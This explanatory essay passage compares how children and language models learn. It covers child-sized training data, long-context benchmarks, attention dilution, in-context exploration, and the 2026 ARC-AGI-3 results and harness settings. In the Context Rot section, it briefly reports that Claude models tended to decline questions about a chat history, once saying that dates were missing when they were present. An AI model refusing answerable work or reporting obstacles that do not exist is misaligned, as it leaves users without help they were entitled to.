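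In the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, about what a child might hear by early adolescence. A stricter version allows 10 million. The organisers supply a mixture of transcribed speech, children's books, subtitles and simple encyclopaedia articles. The competition tests grammar and language understanding, and much of the score depends on whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. In the first year, the winning design outscored models trained on trillions of words.

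The competition also tested ideas about why children need so little language to learn from. In 2023, many teams ordered the training text from easy to hard, to imitate how children learn, but mostly gained nothing. In 2024, no entry in the section that combined text with images beat the organisers' baseline models. Teams that used more computing power tended to do better, partly because they could train on the same text many times, whereas a child hears an overheard remark only once. Since 2025 the rules have allowed no more than ten passes through the text.

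Both experiments changed the models' weights. They show that a network can learn a good deal of vocabulary and grammar by training on child-sized input. They don't show that a model with fixed weights would learn the same things from that input in its context window.

### The data gap and the inheritance from evolution

Large language models learn from far more words than children do. Michael Frank, a developmental psychologist, calls this difference the data gap. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023), he put it at four or five orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. He suggested that children might manage with less because they connect words with what they see and do, learn from people who respond to them, and may start with some concepts already in place.

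The gap is a serious objection to treating pretraining as a childhood, but less of one to Buckman's comparison of pretraining with evolution. Still, evolution could pass on only what fits in the genome. Human DNA has about three billion letters at two bits each, or about 750 megabytes, and it has to specify the rest of the body too. GPT-3's weights take up about 350 gigabytes. The genome might supply a tendency to attend to faces and voices, or a brain that is good at finding patterns in speech, but not English, which is far too recent to be encoded there.

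BabyLM also weakens the case that a learner needs so large an inheritance, at least for grammar. Its networks can start from random weights and still learn much of English grammar from 100 million words. Their designs do carry a small inheritance of another kind, since researchers developed them through years of experiments on other text. Most of the trillions of words in ordinary pretraining probably go towards knowledge that no five-year-old has, such as tax law and programming. Comparing word totals without comparing what each learner can do at the end makes the child look more efficient than the evidence warrants.

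A model given the Kalamang grammar in its context window has already been trained on trillions of words in other languages, so "eight days of hearing" compares it with an infant who has had no such training. The small word-learning models that Wang and colleagues trained on about a year of a child's input are a fairer comparison with a toddler.

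## How much of a long context a model can use

A million-token window has room for about two months of the talk around a toddler, but a model may not be able to use all of it. A model's nominal context length is the amount of text it accepts. Its effective context length is the length up to which it still does a given task well, and this is often much shorter. The effective length depends on the task and the score required to pass, so one model can have several.

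### Planted facts and RULER

The best-known test is called "needle in a haystack". The tester plants a sentence, such as one giving a "magic number", in a long, irrelevant text and then asks about it in nearly the same words. By 2024 most models scored almost perfectly, but the question shares so many words with the planted sentence that a word processor's search function could also find it.

*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) contains 13 harder tasks. Some hide several needles or surround the right one with decoys of the same form. In another, the lines X1 = 12345, X2 = X1 and X3 = X2 appear in that order, far apart in the text, and the model has to list every variable whose value is 12345. In others, the model has to find the most common words in a long list, or answer a question using one paragraph among many irrelevant ones.

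RULER tested 17 models on texts of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. The pass mark was 85.6%, the score of an older model, Llama 2 7B, at 4,000 tokens. All 17 models had advertised context windows of at least 32,000 tokens, but only ten passed at that length. A version of Llama 3 with a million-token window passed only up to 16,000. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro passed at every length.

A model's effective context length depends heavily on the pass mark. Llama 3.1 8B scored 91.6% at 16,000 tokens, 87.4% at 32,000, 84.7% at 64,000 and 77.0% at 128,000. Its effective length is 32,000 tokens by RULER's standard, but it would be 16,000 with a pass mark of 90% and 128,000 with a pass mark of 75%.

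A fixed pass mark also penalizes models whose scores are low but steady. LWM, which has a million-token window, scored 82.3% at 4,000 tokens and so failed at the shortest length, although its score declined slowly at longer lengths. If the rule instead required a model to keep 85% of its own score at 4,000 tokens, LWM's effective length would be 16,000 tokens.

### Questions that share no words with the answer

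*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) uses a relative pass mark of this kind, 85% of a model's score on short texts. It also removes the overlap in wording between question and needle that makes needles easy to find. One question asks which character has been to Helsinki, and the needle mentions that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. To connect the two, the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki.

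Llama 3.1 70B had an effective length of 64,000 tokens on RULER but 2,000 on NoLiMa. GPT-4o, one of the best models at the time, fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens on NoLiMa. Most of the questions need outside knowledge, but a lack of it can't explain the decline, because the models could answer the same questions when the text was short.

Small open models still show the same contrast. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.0% on a question-answering task from RULER and 17.2% on NoLiMa, both at 32,000 tokens.

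### Chroma's "Context Rot"

Longer tests are often harder for reasons besides length, since a longer document may contain more facts to combine. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tried to isolate the effect of length by keeping the question and the passage that answers it the same and changing only the amount of surrounding text. Chroma sells software that retrieves relevant passages for models, so it has a commercial interest in the result, but it published the code for its experiments.

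All 18 models got worse as the text grew, and they got worse faster when the wording of the question was less similar to that of the needle, the sentence containing the answer. Chroma also tested distractors, which are sentences that resemble the needle but don't answer the question. One question asked for the best writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate, which was to write every week, and a distractor gave a college professor's advice to write every day. One distractor lowered scores, four lowered them further, and the harm was greater in longer texts. Oddly, models did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text, and Chroma did not explain why.

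A more realistic experiment used 306 questions about past conversations with a chatbot. The full history averaged about 113,000 tokens, and the relevant parts about 300. Every model did better with just the relevant parts. The gap was largest for the Claude models, mainly because they tended to decline to answer when unsure. In reply to one question, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that the history did not give the dates, although it did.

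Chroma also asked models to copy a long run of the word "apple" with a single "apples" in it. The models became unreliable at this too, but the output grows with the input, so the task tests sustained writing as much as use of the context.

### Scores in 2026

Models have improved very quickly at finding one passage among near-copies. In the eight-needle version of the MRCR test, a long conversation contains eight almost identical requests, such as requests for a poem on the same subject, and the model has to reproduce the reply to a particular one. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) collected the scores of three leading models in March 2026, and OpenAI's September page for *GPT-6 Astra* gives two later scores.

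| Model | 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | Up to a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 96.3% |

The OpenAI scores in the last column are for texts of 512,000 to a million tokens, while the other two are for a million tokens, which is slightly harder. Even so, a task that most leading models failed in the spring was close to solved by the autumn.

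*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested reasoning over long texts and found that several leading models coped well with 128,000 tokens or more, but their scores collapsed when the task itself became harder.

In *Beyond Context Length*, Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026) measured what makes long-context tasks hard. They collected 6,550 questions about real documents of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. For each question, they recorded the share of the document that the answer depends on, how widely that evidence is scattered, and the number of reasoning steps that must happen in order (the depth). Asking which of two films came out first has a depth of two, because a reader can look up the dates in either order but needs both before comparing them.

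In tests of GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two open Qwen models on documents of the same length, scores were lower when tasks involved more evidence, more scattered evidence or deeper reasoning. Doubling the depth of reasoning lowered scores about as much as doubling the length of the document. For the same task, scores on fairly long documents were 2.0 percentage points lower than on fairly short ones when the evidence was widely scattered, and 1.1 points lower when it was close together.

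Qin and colleagues call the first of these declines sharp and the second relatively stable, which overstates a difference of less than a point. But they may have underestimated the effect of depth. They had two models count the steps for each question, and the two agreed only 66% of the time. Errors in such counts usually make a relationship look weaker than it is.

### Attention spread over many tokens

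A transformer connects distant parts of a text through an operation called attention. To process a token, the network scores each earlier token for relevance and converts the scores into shares that add up to one. A token's share is e raised to the power of its score, divided by the sum of that quantity over all the tokens. The network then draws information from each token in proportion to its share.

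Suppose that one relevant token scores s + D and that n other tokens all score s. The relevant token's share is

e^(s+D) / (e^(s+D) + n·e^s) = e^D / (e^D + n)

The relevant token gets half the attention when its lead D equals ln n, where n is the number of competitors. That lead is about 6.9 for a thousand competitors and 13.8 for a million. If the lead stays at 6.9 as the text grows, the token's share falls from 50% with a thousand competitors to 9% with ten thousand and 0.1% with a million.

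A model can still use a long context despite this dilution, because the lead a relevant token needs in its score grows by only 2.3 each time the text gets ten times longer. A well-trained model can learn to score relevant tokens more sharply. It also performs many attention operations at once, over many layers, so relevant information can get through even if it never receives half the attention in any one of them.

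A distractor is much harder to overcome than ordinary text. If the relevant token scores 13.8 points above each of a million ordinary tokens, a single distractor scoring one point below the relevant token takes as much attention as about 370,000 ordinary ones. This fits a test in which Hsieh and colleagues filled the whole haystack with decoy needles, where the model Yi-34B lost about 40 points at 256,000 tokens and often gave a number located near the right one in the text. *UNREAL* (2026) similarly found that passages a search had selected as seemingly relevant lowered NoLiMa scores more than random passages did, and that the gap grew as the researchers added more of them.

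Dilution is only part of the explanation. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that models did worse on longer inputs even when they could find everything they needed. They still did worse when the researchers blocked attention to all the irrelevant tokens, so those tokens could not compete with the relevant ones.

### Unfamiliar positions

Attention by itself does not depend on word order. Most models add this information by rotating parts of each token's representation through angles that depend on its position. Some parts rotate quickly and others slowly, like the hands of a clock, and the difference between two tokens' angles shows how far apart they are. The slowest parts may complete only a fraction of a turn in the longest training text, so a longer text can produce angles that did not occur in training.

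Scores can drop abruptly when a text is longer than the model's window. Of the five models in RULER with windows of 32,000 tokens, four scored below 3% at 64,000. Developers can avoid this by slowing the hands down. At a quarter of the speed, a text of 128,000 tokens stays within the angles the network learned from 32,000. But the angle between neighbouring tokens also shrinks to a quarter, which makes their order harder to detect, so newer methods slow some hands more than others.

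A model may get little practice even with angles that fall within the training range. Most documents are short, and few of the long ones require a reader to connect the first page with the last. Long distances are also rarer than short ones within any text. A text of L tokens has L − d pairs of tokens that are d apart, so a text of a million tokens contains 999,999 pairs of neighbours and only one pair that spans the whole text.

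Adjusting the position signals can recover some of the lost performance without retraining. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* reports results for two methods on Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 17.2% on NoLiMa at 32,000 tokens without them. Replacing distances rarely seen in training with more familiar ones raised the score to 26.7%, and adjusting the signals according to the question raised it to 29.1%. With the second method, the model's score still fell by nearly half between 4,000 tokens, where it was 56.5%, and 32,000.

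### Remedies and what they lose

Training a model on longer texts usually helps it use a longer context, but not always. A version of LWM trained on texts of up to a million tokens did worse at 256,000 tokens than a version trained on texts of up to 512,000, probably because it wasn't trained long enough to adjust to its new position signals. Qwen2 72B, trained on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, had a longer effective length on RULER than the version of Llama 3 trained on texts of up to a million.

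Training on long texts also takes a lot of computation. Ordinary attention compares every token with every earlier one, which takes about n²/2 comparisons for a text of n tokens. A million tokens need about 500 billion comparisons for each attention operation in each layer, and a text ten times as long needs a hundred times as many.

Sparse attention reduces computation by letting each token attend to only some of the earlier ones. DeepSeek's V3.2 (2025) selects 2,048 of them. This also reduces dilution, because a relevant token needs an attention score only 7.6 higher than those of 2,048 competitors to get half the attention. But the model loses access to whatever the selection misses. If the question is about Helsinki, a quick relevance check is likely to miss a sentence about the city's Kiasma museum. Selection works well when the evidence is compact. On the LOFT test, the model in *UNREAL*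 did better with selected passages than with the full text, regardless of how many were selected. Selection should help less when the answer depends on most of the text, as in counting common words.

Recurrent networks instead read a text in order and keep updating an internal state of fixed size, so reading the millionth token takes no more computation than reading the thousandth. But a fixed-size state cannot hold every detail of an ever longer text, and the network has to discard details before it receives the question. Two early recurrent models, Mamba and RWKV, did much worse on RULER than Llama 2 7B at lengths up to 4,000 tokens.

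Hybrids keep a few ordinary attention layers to recover exact details. The two models in *Jamba-1.5* (2024), which combine Mamba layers with attention, passed RULER at 256,000 tokens, a greater length than any other model in the developers' comparison achieved. But on NoLiMa, the smaller of the two had an effective length of less than 1,000 tokens. So a design that can retrieve a fact from far back in the context may still have trouble identifying when the fact is relevant.

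### When examples accumulate

Looking up a fact is only a small part of learning. If a model can learn a skill from its context, it should get better as it reads more examples, and often it does. Agarwal and colleagues put hundreds or thousands of examples in the context and found large gains on many tasks. On a set of competition mathematics problems, though, performance eventually declined as they added more examples, and they could not explain why.

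Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, also found that when models sorted text into many categories, accuracy kept rising as the prompt grew to hundreds or thousands of examples. Giving the model only the examples most similar to each question worked very well when the collection to choose from was small, but gained less as the collection grew. They concluded that most of the benefit of a long prompt came from the model attending to similar examples, not from learning the task better. The Kalamang translations fit this conclusion, since Gemini did better with a few examples chosen for each word than with the whole grammar book.

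In a long context, a model can also copy a worked example instead of using it as a guide. The prompt for RULER's common-words task began with one worked example. Yi-34B used it as intended with short texts, but at 128,000 tokens it copied more than 80% of its output from the example.

A rising score therefore doesn't show that later learning builds on earlier learning. A child learns to count, then to add by counting on, and then to multiply by adding repeatedly. A child who forgets how to add can't multiply this way either. By contrast, a model with a thousand labelled film reviews in its context can lose half of them and still label the next review correctly.

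Two tests come closest to measuring cumulative learning. One is RULER's chains of names, where Yi-34B made more mistakes as the chains got longer. The other, by Qin and colleagues, measured reasoning depth. Scores were lowest on questions that combined deep reasoning with scattered evidence, at 8 points below average. But 62% of those questions came from a single set about scientific articles. Without that set, the penalty for deep reasoning when evidence was scattered shrank from 6.7 points to 0.8.

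The structure of transformers is another reason to expect trouble with long contexts. As a transformer reads, a result computed at one token can affect a later token only in a higher layer, so a chain of dependent steps can't be longer than the number of layers, usually between a few dozen and a little over a hundred. Models get around this by writing out intermediate results and reading them back, which takes up more of the context.

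A better test would teach a series of invented skills, each requiring the one before, with unrelated text between the lessons. If a model does worse on the tenth skill than it does without the unrelated text, the distance between lessons is interfering with its ability to build on what it has learned. A lookup test would miss this problem if the model could still recite every lesson.

### What a child keeps

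Children would do very badly on most of these tests. A four-year-old has heard millions of words but could hardly repeat a sentence from a few days ago, let alone the third of eight similar ones. Yet the child has learned from those forgotten sentences how to form plurals, follow a story and argue.

In some unusual cases, people have learned language and general knowledge despite remembering little of what was said to them. *Differential Effects of Early Hippocampal Pathology on Episodic and Semantic Memory* (Vargha-Khadem et al., 1997) describes three young people whose hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for remembering events, was damaged between birth and age nine. They could not reliably recall what had happened that day or find their way around familiar places. But all three had attended mainstream schools, and their speech, reading and general knowledge were in the low average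 to average range.

A model with fixed weights can reproduce a sentence from half a million tokens ago, but it can use what the sentence taught only while the text, or something derived from it, remains in the context. A child who has learned a plural can use it without searching through everything their parents said.

The size of the context window is a poor measure of how much a learner can learn. Adults can keep only about four unrelated items in mind at once, according to a widely cited estimate by the psychologist Nelson Cowan, and young children manage fewer. A window of a million tokens is enormous by comparison, yet children learn a whole language with their smaller working memory.

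## Learning by trying things out

A child with a new toy chooses what to press, sees what happens and chooses again, so what the child learns depends partly on the child's own decisions, whereas a model that reads a grammar book doesn't choose which sentences the book contains. Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI that deals with learning by trial. A system acts, sometimes receives a reward, and comes to favour the actions that led to it. Ordinarily the rewards change the weights of the system's neural network. During in-context reinforcement learning, the weights stay fixed, but the context window holds a record of the network's past actions and their results, and the network acts better as the record grows.

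### Two slot machines

Anyone who learns this way has to decide when to stop trying things. Mathematicians study the problem with the two-armed bandit, named after an old nickname for slot machines. Suppose a player knows from long experience that machine A pays a dollar on 60% of turns. Machine B is new. It is equally likely to be a generous machine that pays on 90% of turns or a mean one that pays on 20%, so its average payout is

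0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.55 dollars

With one turn left, the player should exploit, which means choosing whatever looks best now, in this case A. With ten turns left, A would earn $6.00 on average, but the player does better to explore. The player can try B once, stay with it if it pays and go back to A if it doesn't. A win raises the chance that B is generous from 50% to 82% and its expected payout to about 77 cents, so this plan earns

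0.55 + 9 × (0.55 × 0.773 + 0.45 × 0.60) ≈ 6.8 dollars

Trying B costs five cents on the first turn and gains nine or ten cents on each later one. A player who always picks the machine with the higher estimate never tries B, so never finds out whether the estimate for B was wrong.

A learner can explore at random by occasionally picking any option. In directed exploration, the learner instead favours options it knows little about, often by adding a bonus to each option's average reward. The bonus shrinks as the learner tries that option more.

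### Training a network to explore

In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) taught a network to learn from reward by having it imitate another learner. They ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many separate tasks and saved the full history of each run, from the first clumsy attempts to the last skilled ones. Then they trained a transformer to predict each action from everything before it. Later actions in a history are better than earlier ones, so the network can predict them well only if it captures how past rewards lead to improvement. They then froze the weights and gave the network new tasks with an empty context.

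In one task, the network moved around a dark room laid out as a nine-by-nine grid. It was given its own position but not the reward's, and each attempt lasted 20 steps. It wandered at first, then went to the reward more directly on later attempts. A network trained only on expert play did not learn to search this way, since an expert already knows where to go. The improvement appeared only when the context was long enough to cover several attempts, presumably because a shorter one included the network's recent moves but not enough to show whether it was getting better.

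In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team used rewards directly instead of a teacher. Their agent, AdA, moved a simulated body around three-dimensional rooms where objects could turn into other objects, sometimes under hidden rules. One test required it to hold a black cube that did not exist at the start. Bringing the right pair of objects together produced the cube, while bringing the wrong pair together made them disappear. AdA had several attempts at each task. The room reset between attempts, but AdA kept its memory. Rewards from every attempt counted, so using the first attempt to experiment could increase its total reward. On handmade tasks it had not trained on, AdA improved within a few attempts, about as fast as human players.

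AdA needed billions of training steps to become an agent that adapts in minutes. Those steps slowly changed its weights until it had learned a way of exploring, which it then applied to new rooms, learning quickly from what was in its context. The regression networks of Raventós and colleagues similarly learned a general method from many examples of it.

### Language models with five buttons

Early chatbots had no such training in exploration. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 bandit problems described in the prompt. The harder version had five buttons. One paid out 60% of the time, and each of the others paid out 40% of the time. The model made 100 choices, with its earlier choices and their results in the context.

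Almost every set-up failed, usually because the model settled on a button early and never tried the best one again. The exception was GPT-4 with a hint about exploring, an instruction to reason before each choice, and a table showing how often it had pressed each button and each button's average reward. GPT-4 failed when it got the same history as a plain list, so it could use a summary prepared by a program but didn't reliably make its own.

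A hundred turns is too few to identify the best button with confidence. If a player presses each one 20 times, the standard error of the difference between two averages is

√(2 × 0.24 / 20) ≈ 0.15

while the true difference is 0.20. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore looked at whether a model kept exploring, rather than just at its winnings.

Later work suggests that the trouble came from how the models were trained rather than from their fixed weights. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues found that Google's Gemma 2 models reasoned correctly about a bandit problem 87% of the time. Even then, the models chose the button with the best average so far in 58% of cases and the one their reasoning favoured in only 21%. Rewarding them for good choices narrowed the gap between their reasoning and their choices. In *EVOLvE* (2024), Nie, Su and colleagues trained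 small models on the choices of a directed-exploration algorithm, much as Laskin and colleagues had done. These models then explored better than larger models without the training.

Models trained to reason at length also explored better. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast to Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) compared models with people in a game where players combine elements, such as water and fire, to discover new ones. Most models discovered fewer elements than people did, but OpenAI's o1, one of the first reasoning models, discovered more.

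### What makes a child explore

Children explore selectively. In *Serious Fun*, Laura Schulz and Elizabeth Bonawitz (2007) showed preschoolers a box with two levers and two toys that popped out of the top. For some children, an adult and the child pressed both levers at once and both toys appeared, so the child couldn't tell which lever worked which toy. Other children saw the levers work separately. The experimenters then left each child to play with the old box and a new one. Children who had seen the levers work separately mostly went to the new box, while those who had only seen them pressed together spent more of their time with the old one.

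Young children can also run tests to find out what they want to know. In *Where Science Starts*, Cook, Goodman and Schulz (2011) gave preschoolers beads that might or might not set off a machine, some of which came in pairs. When the children had reason to think that only some beads worked, they were much more likely to separate a pair and test each bead alone. Most of the older children in Klahr and Nigam's study who had not been taught to test one thing at a time failed to do so with ramps. The tasks were very different, and a ramp has more things to vary than a pair of beads, but children may be able to isolate a cause in play years before they can plan a whole series of fair tests.

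To an adult, children's choices often look random. Eric Schulz, Charley Wu and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Searching for Rewards Like a Child Means Less Generalization and More Directed Exploration*. They compared 55 children aged seven and eight, 55 aged nine to eleven, and 50 adults. Each player clicked on tiles in a grid to collect points, and neighbouring tiles had similar values. The researchers then fitted a formula to each player's clicks:

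attraction of a tile = expected points + β × uncertainty

The constant β measures directed exploration, which is how strongly a player aims for tiles they know little about. Two other constants measure how far a player generalises from one tile to its neighbours and how random their choices are. Children had a higher β than adults and earned fewer points as a result. They also generalised less, but the randomness of their choices didn't reliably differ from that of adults.

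In return, children come to understand better how things work, at least in some tasks. Liquin and Gopnik (2022), in *Children Are More Exploratory and Learn More Than Adults in an Approach-Avoid Task*, used a game in which an early loss could lead players to avoid a whole class of objects, some of which were safe. Adults tended to stay away, so they never corrected their mistake, like the player who never tries machine B. Young children tried more of the objects and learned the true rule more often, even though they too expected exploring to be costly. When the researchers gave adults the evidence that children had typically gathered, the adults learned as well as the children.

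### The blicket detector

Alison Gopnik, Eliza Kosoy and their colleagues have tested children and AI systems with the same toy, a box that lights up when the right blocks, called "blickets", are placed on it. Sometimes one blicket is enough, and sometimes the box needs two together. When one is enough, a learner with three blocks can find every blicket by testing each block alone. If the box needs two, all three of those tests fail, and a learner who stops there will conclude that none of the blocks works.

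In *When Children Are Better (or at Least More Open-Minded) Learners Than Adults* (2014), Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues showed people evidence that a box needed two "blickets", blocks with a special power, to turn on, and then gave them new blocks. Four- and five-year-olds applied this unusual rule to the new blocks more readily than adults, who tended to keep assuming that one blicket was enough. Kosoy and colleagues built a computer version of the toy and reported in *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022) that children explored it quite differently from an algorithm that sought the most information at every step. In *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (2023), they found that many of the AI methods of the time had trouble applying a rule such as "two are needed" to new blocks.

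In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) later had language models explore a text version of the blicket task. The models were good at finding single causes but much worse when the box needed two blickets, even when the evidence was equally strong. Their answers looked like those of adults rather than children. The models may have picked up this habit from text that adults wrote. They did better when the researchers had them list several possible rules and eliminate them one at a time.

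### Games without instructions

These toys have few parts, and the learner usually knows what the task is. By contrast, ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small video games that ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes as having no instructions, rules or stated goals. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reactions don't matter.

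The ARC Prize Foundation, which the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded, describes the games' design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The games contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". They rely only on very basic ideas, such as that objects persist and can collide. The first level of each game is easy and lets the player discover how things work. Later levels combine what the player learned earlier, and random play must succeed at them less than once in 10,000 tries.

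ARC-AGI-3 is an unusually good test of whether a skill is new. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps 110 of the games private, so they should be absent from training data. Random play scores near zero, and a player can't finish a game without applying what they learned in one level to the next.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes, compared with people seeing the game for the first time. If the typical successful person needed h actions for a level and the model needed a, the model scores

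(h / a)²

up to a maximum of 115%. Later levels carry more weight, so in a game with five levels the first counts for 1/15 of the total and the fifth for 5/15. Suppose a model completes the first level at human speed, takes twice as many actions as a person on the second and third, and then gets stuck. It scores

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) / 15 = 15%

although it has finished three levels out of five. Thinking is free under this rule, because only moves in the game count.

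The 100% human score that ARC Prize reports means playing about as well as a typical successful person on every level, which is well above what the average tester managed. About ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished it. The forum user momom2 objected that this nearly guarantees a high human score, because scores are measured against the median of the people who succeeded. The published results partly support this objection. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the counts for the 25 public games add up to 342 attempts, of which people completed 145, or 42%. All ten players finished one game, but only two of 14 finished another. OpenAI estimated the average tester's score at 48%.

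### From 0.5% to 100%

The first models scored far below even the 48%. The best score in March 2026 was 0.5%, from Claude Opus 4.6. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings to explain why their successors still scored below half a percent. The models often identified what a key did but not what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its sixth move that one key turned a bucket and another dipped it in paint, but it never identified the goal, which was to use them to copy a picture in the corner.

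Both models also mistook new games for familiar ones, including Tetris, Frogger and Pong, and wasted moves on rules that didn't apply. On the Bayesian account, they were trying to retrieve a known task when they needed to learn a new one. A model could also win a level without learning the game. Opus 4.7 solved one opening level in 37 moves while working from the false rule that a click teleported its character. The second level required the real rule, and the model got stuck because it kept using the false one.

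Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% by July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% soon afterwards. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the model because the organisation had tested it with two harnesses, the software that controls what a model sees and keeps. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the results that the foundation released on 4 December.

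| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Harness using the developer's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. According to ARC Prize, it wrote each game's rules in its own compact notation, which it used to track the state and plan its moves. When models failed in the spring, they did almost the opposite, detecting local effects but building no general picture from them.

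Developers may have prepared their models for this kind of game. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that they prepared models for its two earlier tests, perhaps by accident. It found that Gemini 3 used the tests' number codes for colours when nobody had mentioned them. ARC-AGI-3's private games were designed to differ from the public ones, so practice on similar games could hardly give a model the answers, but it could teach the model a better way to explore an unfamiliar game, as AdA's training did.

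### What the model could remember between moves

OpenAI discovered the reason for the gap between the last two columns of the table. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, was so bad at simple puzzle games. Its researchers found two causes in the standard harness. First, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Second, once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part.

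Each picture of the grid has 4,096 squares, so at one character per square about 40 pictures fill that space. A person may need around 50 moves for one of the longer levels. The model could therefore lose the opening level, which teaches the basics, before it finished a later one.

OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, in which the model's software summarises a long record and continues from the summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. The weights were the same in both tests, and the researchers changed only what earlier information was available to the model.

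Some of the failures that ARC Prize found in the spring may have had the same cause. GPT-5.5 would find the right idea about a game, then go on to compare the game to Tetris, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi instead of committing to that idea. Poor judgement could explain this, but a good player might do the same after forgetting the reasons for each decision.

ARC Prize had deliberately chosen a plain harness. Its early tests showed that a specially built one could raise Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but leave it at 0% on another, so scores from such a harness can reflect its designers' cleverness rather than the model's. The Decoder reported that Chollet accepted OpenAI's settings because they were not made for this test and any customer could use them. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

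Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. But the title overstates the harness's effect. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with much the same help with memory, and on easier games, so most of the gap between 38.3% and 99.9% must come from the newer model.

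One of Astra's results complicates OpenAI's explanation. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the harness that used OpenAI's settings, even though there can't have been much private reasoning to keep in that run. Perhaps the model reasoned in its visible replies, or perhaps an intact history of the game matters more than the private reasoning.

Other teams have solved the memory problem differently. Alexis Fox and colleagues won the 2026 competition's best paper prize with a system that keeps a complete record of the game and lets the model search it with code. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) had a model test its guesses in short bursts of moves and save confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files, which it could read after its context filled up. The system was not trained on the test games and scored 75.56%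 on the competition's public leaderboard, running on a single graphics card without internet access. In 2024, GPT-4 explored its five buttons properly only with a similar summary, a table of what it had learned so far, whereas Frieder's agent and Astra can write such summaries themselves.

### Where play still differs

In ARC-AGI-3, players have to discover what counts as winning, though models are told in the standard prompt that they are playing a game and that their goal is to win. Children often ignore the obvious goal. Chu and Schulz (2023), in *Not Playing by the Rules*, found that four- and five-year-olds fetched things efficiently when they had a job to do, but took needlessly difficult routes to the same things when playing. A child who pressed a key twenty times because it made a nice pattern would score badly on ARC-AGI-3, but might learn something about the game that an efficient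 player missed.

Children are also curious without being asked. Stahl and Feigenson (2015), in *Observing the Unexpected Enhances Infants' Learning and Exploration*, showed 11-month-olds a ball that seemed to pass through a wall or a toy car that seemed to float in mid-air. Infants who had seen an object go through the wall tended to bang it on the table, and those who had seen one float tended to drop it. AI researchers can imitate this curiosity in training by rewarding a network for encountering things it failed to predict. In *Curiosity-Driven Exploration by Self-Supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) used the network's error in predicting what would happen next as the reward. A known weakness is that such a network may stay in front of a television showing random static, which it can never predict. A deployed language model may have learned in training to investigate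 surprises, but it has no chance to do so until somebody gives it a task.

Children explore with their bodies. Adolph, Cole and colleagues (2012), in *How Do You Learn to Walk?*, watched toddlers of 12 to 19 months at play and counted an average of 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour. The toddlers had to cope with slopes, tiredness and furniture all at once. ARC-AGI-3 has none of these difficulties, and its games always respond to the same move in the same way. AdA controlled a simulated body that could not get hurt.

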